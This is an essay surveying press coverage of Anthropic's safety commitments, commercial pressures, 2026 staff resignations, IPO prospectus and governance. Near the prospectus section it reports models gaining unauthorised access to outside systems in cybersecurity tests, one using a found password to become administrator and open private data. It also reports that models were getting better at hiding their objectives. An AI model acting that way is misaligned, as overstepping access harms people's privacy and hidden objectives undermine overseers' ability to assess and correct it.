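"Safety" has several meanings in this argument. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, explained its appeal with the question "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" That kind of reliability benefits every customer, but it is different from protection against bioweapons.

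Kahn found that the mission also benefited Anthropic commercially by helping it keep its researchers when Meta was reportedly offering experienced people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that staff who joined for the safety mission may lose morale or leave if they feel the company is not living up to its values. This risk gives the company a financial reason to keep its promises, at least those that its employees care about and can check.

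Goldman had made the same case more mildly in September 2025, in a report on the Frontier Red Team, about 15 researchers who test Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities and publicise what they find. The team belongs to the policy division under Clark, while similar teams at other companies are closer to research and security. Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and studies this kind of testing, told Goldman that the arrangement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Clark expected the team's work to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI, but said its main purpose was to learn about safety.

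### The Atlantic and the strain of growth

In January 2026 The Atlantic published a less comfortable profile by Matteo Wong. He met employees who would have liked AI development to go more slowly but thought no single company could set a slower pace. The people Roose met in 2023 were afraid of the technology, while Wong's subjects were uneasy about the speed of their own work and attributed that speed to causes outside the company.

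They may be right, and Kaplan gave much the same reason in February for dropping the safety pledge. But the belief is also convenient for people whose employer is growing tenfold a year, because it lets them regret the pace without changing it. If staff at every leading company believe the same thing, they are caught in the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei described to Perrigo.

Wong also pressed Amodei about money from the Persian Gulf. In the summer of 2025, Wired had published a leaked message in which Amodei told employees why Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, a decision Kahn described as reluctant. Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult rule for a business to follow. Anthropic later took money from the governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which Weinberg and colleagues describe as authoritarian.

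Amodei told Wong that the company had never promised to refuse such money. That answers a charge of breaking a promise, but the harder question is whether the investment fits his stated views. He has written that democracies should use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and told Kahn that people should worry about authoritarian governments getting powerful AI. Owning shares does not give a government control of a model, so the investment can be reconciled with these views. Still, Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance, told The Information that a company that must keep raising money gives its investors "tremendous power". Perrigo had raised a similar worry in 2024.

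Vox and TIME had disclosed links to Anthropic's investors, which might have made their coverage too kind. The Atlantic disclosed a corporate partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which might have had the opposite effect. But Wong's central criticism is that no company feels able to slow the race, which reflects badly on OpenAI too.

A month later Amodei described the tension himself, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff". He added that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the remarks in Fortune on 17 February 2026, under a headline in which Amodei "admits his company struggles to balance safety with profits".

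This and what he had told the same magazine in December can both be true, though they sound like opposites. Work that makes Claude reliable helps to sell it, while work on catastrophic risks costs money that competitors may not spend. Amodei also said that Anthropic was trying to keep its "10x revenue curve" going. When asked about growth at that rate, he had told Kahn that he was "not that crazy" an optimist. The new valuation of $380 billion was about 27 times annualized revenue. That price makes sense only if sales keep rising steeply, so each funding round increased the growth the company had to deliver.

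### Safety decisions and the pressure of money

Amodei's admission is evidence of pressure, but neither he nor Quiroz-Gutierrez named a test that Anthropic had cut short or a model that it had released too early. Quiroz-Gutierrez's other main source, the analyst Brian Jackson, talked about anxious investors and the high cost of answering each prompt.

The Gulf investment comes closer, since Anthropic plainly set aside a reluctance on principle because it needed capital. But that decision concerned who could own part of the company and profit from it, and none of the reports connects it to a change in how Anthropic tests or releases models.

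Weinberg and colleagues also count the pledge Anthropic dropped in February 2026 among the concessions Amodei made to stay ahead of competitors. Dropping it was a safety decision, but Anthropic gave competition as the reason, and no reporter has produced a document or witness showing that it was done because of sales or investors. Competitive and commercial motives are hard to separate, because a company that falls behind its rivals also loses revenue.

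In the one detailed account of a direct conflict between money and safety, Anthropic chose safety. While the company was developing its Claude 4 models in 2025, researchers became concerned that the models might be especially good at helping people make bioweapons. Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI models that flag dangerous conversations, but they were expensive to run and often flagged harmless conversations. The finance team complained that the classifiers were reducing profit margins, and Amodei replied that they were necessary, according to one unnamed person quoted by Weinberg and colleagues. The classifiers raised costs and probably annoyed some customers, so they do not fit Kahn's account of safety as a selling point, and they are better evidence of commitment to safety for that reason.

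This is only one story from one anonymous source, and it flatters Amodei. Reporters may also have missed cases that had the opposite outcome. The people who leaked sales figures and forecasts knew Anthropic's finances, but few of them would have been present when the company decided whether a model was safe to release.

Anthropic could also afford the classifiers, as its annualized revenue more than tripled between March and September of that year. But Herb Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told Goldman that September that the test of the company's seriousness was whether it would put its business interests second when its own policy team raised a legitimate national security concern. He said the answer would depend on who was in charge at the time, and that nobody could know whether the same leaders would still be there in two years.

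## Coverage of the 2026 resignations and stock market listing

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock market listing. The company's warnings about AI would soon reach people deciding whether to buy its shares. Commentators had already revived a charge that Roose heard from sceptics in 2023, that the warnings were a way to sell the product.

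### The charge that warnings are marketing

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* based its argument partly on timing. In January, Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a long essay on the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. The magazine called the essay "a pitch deck too" and argued that its main themes all served a commercial purpose as well. In its account, describing AI as the most consequential technology in history warns the public but also excites investors, presenting a company as the responsible one sets it apart from its competitors, and citing the threat from China makes the next funding round feel patriotic.

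The timing proves little, since investors had almost certainly begun negotiating a round of that size before the essay came out. The magazine argued more convincingly that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws, interpretability research and progressive taxation, seemed too mild for someone who thinks AI might destabilise civilisation within a year or two. Amodei had partly explained this in the essay, complaining that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

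The New Republic stopped short of calling this hypocrisy. It described the companies as trapped, because if one of them stopped, its employees would defect, its investors would sue and China would carry on. But an executive in that position may well believe his warnings, so this explanation weakens the magazine's doubts about Amodei's sincerity.

Cal Newport's guest essay for *The New York Times* that June, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, was harsher. Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, used "doom trolling" to mean a company solemnly describing the harm its product will do while acting helpless to prevent it. His main example was an Anthropic report on AI systems that might soon design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that the world should slow down "if it were possible", but implied that it would keep going as long as less cautious developers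 did.

Newport argued that the companies' warnings had only two explanations, and considered both "monstrous". If the companies really believed that their products might wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, they must stop at once and lobby for everyone else to stop. If they did not believe it, they were frightening millions of people for money. They might have wanted to make their technology look powerful before a listing, or to attract engineers who shared the fear. The investor David Sacks had suggested another motive, that Anthropic wanted regulation to hold back smaller competitors.

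A third possibility is Anthropic's usual defence, that stopping alone would leave the technology to people who care less. Newport rejected this on principle. He wrote that another person's possible wrongdoing gives nobody the right to do something similar, and that American biotech companies in the 1990s had lobbied for limits on genetic engineering instead of racing to clone humans first. He did not try to show that the world would be safer if Anthropic withdrew, although the company's defence depends on the claim that it would not be.

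The order of events counts against the cynical explanation. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Amodei also raised alarms when doing so could only hinder business. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of The Information's summer profile, recounts that before GPT-3's training began, his safety team at OpenAI worried that the model might reach human-level ability. Their worries helped delay Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months.

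Anthropic's warnings about AI can also cost it money. By August the chief executives of Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and Meta had all criticised Amodei directly or indirectly, some of them for his pessimism. Microsoft is one of the few large customers Anthropic depends on. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company's draft prospectus described the returns on its safety spending as unclear.

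Both sides can cite Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld in April because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic released a version with added safeguards in June, and Newport wondered why it could not have added them in April. The Trump administration then put the new models on an export-control list, citing national security, and Anthropic had to disable access for a time. Newport thought the government was partly calling the company's bluff. If the warning was a publicity stunt, though, it was an expensive one, because a company that calls its product dangerous may lose permission to sell it.

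Still, a sincere warning can also be good marketing, so evidence that Anthropic means its warnings doesn't rule out a commercial motive. If Anthropic chose its warnings for commercial effect, we would expect it to emphasise dangers that make Claude look powerful, say less to people who could punish it, and talk differently in private. Amodei's refusal to promote a more cheerful message at a closed meeting with investors is evidence against this. Internal messages that planned a warning around a product launch or funding round would be strong evidence for it, but neither Newport nor The New Republic cited any. The clearest test would be for Anthropic to hold back a finished model while its rivals sold theirs, for reasons that outsiders could check.

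### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's reply

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that Coxon's post on X had passed 100 million views within days. By December it had over 170 million, according to *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

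Others had left with warnings before Coxon. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February, writing that "the world is in peril", and his post appeared on about 1 million people's screens in two days. Jan Leike's complaint on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thought Coxon's argument was much the same as theirs but the audience had changed. Most Americans had turned against new data centres during 2026, and politicians from both parties were ready to listen. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg also warned that a claim can spread just because people keep seeing it, so Coxon's huge audience did not make him more likely to be right.

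His colleagues' reactions are better evidence. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger, whom Matthews had watched plan a deceptive version of Claude in 2023, now led the company's Alignment Science team. He publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. A company that sells itself as the safe choice gains nothing when the head of its alignment team says this two months before a listing. The episode makes Newport's cynical explanation less likely but supports his other one, that people who believe in the danger are building the technology anyway.

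Business reporters anticipated the listing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried to draft one for Anthropic's lawyers.

Amodei replied to Coxon with an essay that called for the whole industry to slow down. He set out plans for companies and countries to coordinate and proposed that independent evaluators work inside Anthropic and other laboratories. He wrote that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast was "reckless", and that Anthropic had looked for "a middle way".

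The idea predated the resignation. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Coxon probably did more to hasten Amodei's essay than to change his views.

The essay also did not commit Anthropic to slowing down by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, read the company's prospectus in October and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would accept the embedded evaluators on its own but would do the rest only if the industry joined in. This had been its position since it dropped its pledge in February. Coxon had accused the companies of racing, and Amodei in effect agreed that the race was dangerous and asked for help ending it.

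*Saturday Night Live*, the American comedy programme, made the same point in a sketch that month. Jane Wickline, playing Amodei, said that the leaders of the major AI companies had talked and agreed, "We do not condone what we are doing." Her last line was "I urge you to urge me to stop." The joke depends on Amodei meaning what he says. A character who only pretended to be afraid would have been easier to mock, but by September audiences perhaps no longer recognised Amodei in that portrayal.

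### The warning in the prospectus

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October, and most outlets led with its warning that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay (2026) quoted the warning at the greatest length, in the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that the systems could pose these risks if companies did not develop and run them with enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misused or weaponised them or gave them a high degree of autonomy.

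NPR later quoted a different sentence, in which the risks were "to society" and depended on whether companies developed and deployed the systems "responsibly". Ortutay was writing about the original filing and NPR linked to an amended one, so Anthropic may have changed the wording between versions. The reporters may also have quoted different passages, since Mowshowitz found the document highly repetitive.

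Shorter accounts of the warning left out its conditions. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) said Anthropic thought its products could pose "existential risk to humanity", which matches neither of the longer quotations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also applied the warning to the technology Anthropic sells, but the sentence Ortutay quoted is about advanced AI from any company. Anthropic did warn elsewhere in the filing that its own models might escape its control, so the headlines were right about its worries but made this sentence sound blunter than it was.

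Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, wrote that Anthropic's filing contained "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". The risk section ran to nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Most of the section concerns ordinary matters such as staff, computing power and regulation, so it can be unusually long and still contain little about extinction.

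Ortutay suggested that enormous risk combined with enormous potential was in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point". A prospectus is a poor test of this, because companies must by law disclose the risks they know of and can be sued for omitting one. The more awkward disclosures are harder to read as salesmanship. Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then opened a person's private information. Anthropic also admitted that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives, which might make it harder to measure how safe they were.

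### The listing and the Associated Press

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* reported that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in June.

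Reports of Anthropic's value after the listing differ. The Associated Press put it at $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, put it at just over $1.3 trillion that same day, with the shares at about $97. The higher figure appears to include shares that employees and others have a right to receive later, while the lower one appears to include only shares already issued.

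Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* that the shares dropped as low as $75.61 on 24 November and closed at $81.91, below the offer price. At the day's low, the company was worth $999.5 billion, according to Dow Jones figures in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*. The fall from $97 to $81.91 was about 16%. Fortune's comparison of a first-day value of about $1.76 trillion with a later one "closer to" $1 trillion implies a fall of around 40%, but the two values seem to rest on different share counts. On the wider count, Anthropic was still worth nearly $1.5 trillion at the 24 November close.

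Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause of the November fall in Anthropic's shares was unclear. An analyst quoted by Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, called the fall "the real price discovery". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted in June that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation, but no report connected the fall with that status or with any decision about safety.

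*Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026), written for the Associated Press, presents the company's history as a series of contradictions. In Huamani's account, Anthropic warns of catastrophe but keeps building AI. It promises to benefit humanity but has made its founders rich, with Amodei worth $22.7 billion by that afternoon. It also describes terrible dangers and presents itself as the answer to them. Huamani includes a charitable view of this last contradiction, that Anthropic publishes the dangers to be transparent.

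Huamani's strongest evidence came from the nonprofit METR, which had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing more of the work. She wrote that this underscored Coxon's concerns, and it does support his claim that development was speeding up. It is weaker evidence of whether Amodei kept his promise to slow down, because most of the year METR measured came before his September essay.

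Amodei preferred the word "tensions" and told the television channel CNBC that this one was at the heart of the company. He compared Anthropic to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200, and chooses 90 while working out how to do it safely. In this comparison, the chosen pace is still 50 percent faster than before.

At the opening bell he went further, promising that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He did not make the promise conditional on what competitors did. Taken literally, it restores much of what Anthropic gave up in February, but it sets no thresholds for judging whether the company has kept it. The Associated Press reported the promise but did not compare it with what Anthropic had given up.

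### Who controls a listed Anthropic

NPR asked legal scholars whether Anthropic's structure could protect such a promise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders back them.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagined a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model by a couple of months for extra tests. If the trustees wanted to wait, he said, the founders and employees could ally against them and "neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz had found the same possibility in the prospectus, and added that the trust resembled a body for good corporate governance more than one for AI safety. One of its newer members is Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

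Ordinary investors have much less power. The founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, so outsiders cannot outvote them. This protects Anthropic quite well against impatient shareholders, the usual worry about a listing. It offers less protection if the founders want to move faster, although any one of them can save the trust by refusing to sign.

Tallarita and Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worried more about how the money would affect people's judgement. NPR put each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. Tallarita expected the share price to react to any safety decision that hurt profits. Kreps thought the new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

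Each founder sold shares worth about $280 million the day after the listing, according to 虎嗅网. That was roughly 1.4% of a $20 billion stake, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on the share price. They have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but the commitment is voluntary, and a founder who plans to give shares to charity still has a reason to want them to be worth more. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Wealth may affect some of them in the opposite way to what Kreps fears, since a researcher with enough money can afford to object or resign. Neither scholar pointed to a decision at Anthropic that wealth had already distorted.

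Amodei answered that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure" and that a stronger financial position made it easier to do the right thing. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash before the listing. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and Mills noted that some of those contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic must make those payments even if it delays a model, and the founders' voting power doesn't reduce them.

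### The split with the safety movement

For the Fortune article of 28 November, Nolan spoke to three former employees, two other people familiar with the company and outside safety researchers. She described an "acrimonious breakup" between Anthropic and the movement that had supplied most of its early staff. Her sources said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

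Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said that many researchers he knew believed it was "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

Adler was reporting what his acquaintances think, and Nolan did not say how many of them there were. Someone who expects the first superintelligent system to be deadly will fear whichever company is most likely to build it, even if that company is more careful than the rest, so the remark is not a claim that Anthropic is the most careless company. It is an argument against being in front, whereas Anthropic has said since 2023 that safety research requires it to be in front.

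On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. One carried a sign with the last line of the *Saturday Night Live* sketch. The protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build stronger ones without human help. Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it.

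An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create a race to the top and remained true to its vision of systems that "put safety and humans at the center". This statement of intent responds to the charge of betrayal but does not address the objection that Anthropic's own success speeds up the AI race.

Other critics were less severe than Adler. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz credited the company with bold stands that had required considerable sacrifice and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he thought it inadequate. He wrote that a company could be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment", and that people's opinions of Anthropic would depend on how hard they thought the problem was.

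Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, seemed to contradict Fortune. He saw the listing as a triumph for effective altruists because it had made many of those at Anthropic very rich, and he disliked the influence their money would buy. The two accounts are mostly about different people, since effective altruists with Anthropic shares became rich in the same months that safety researchers without shares were losing faith in the company.
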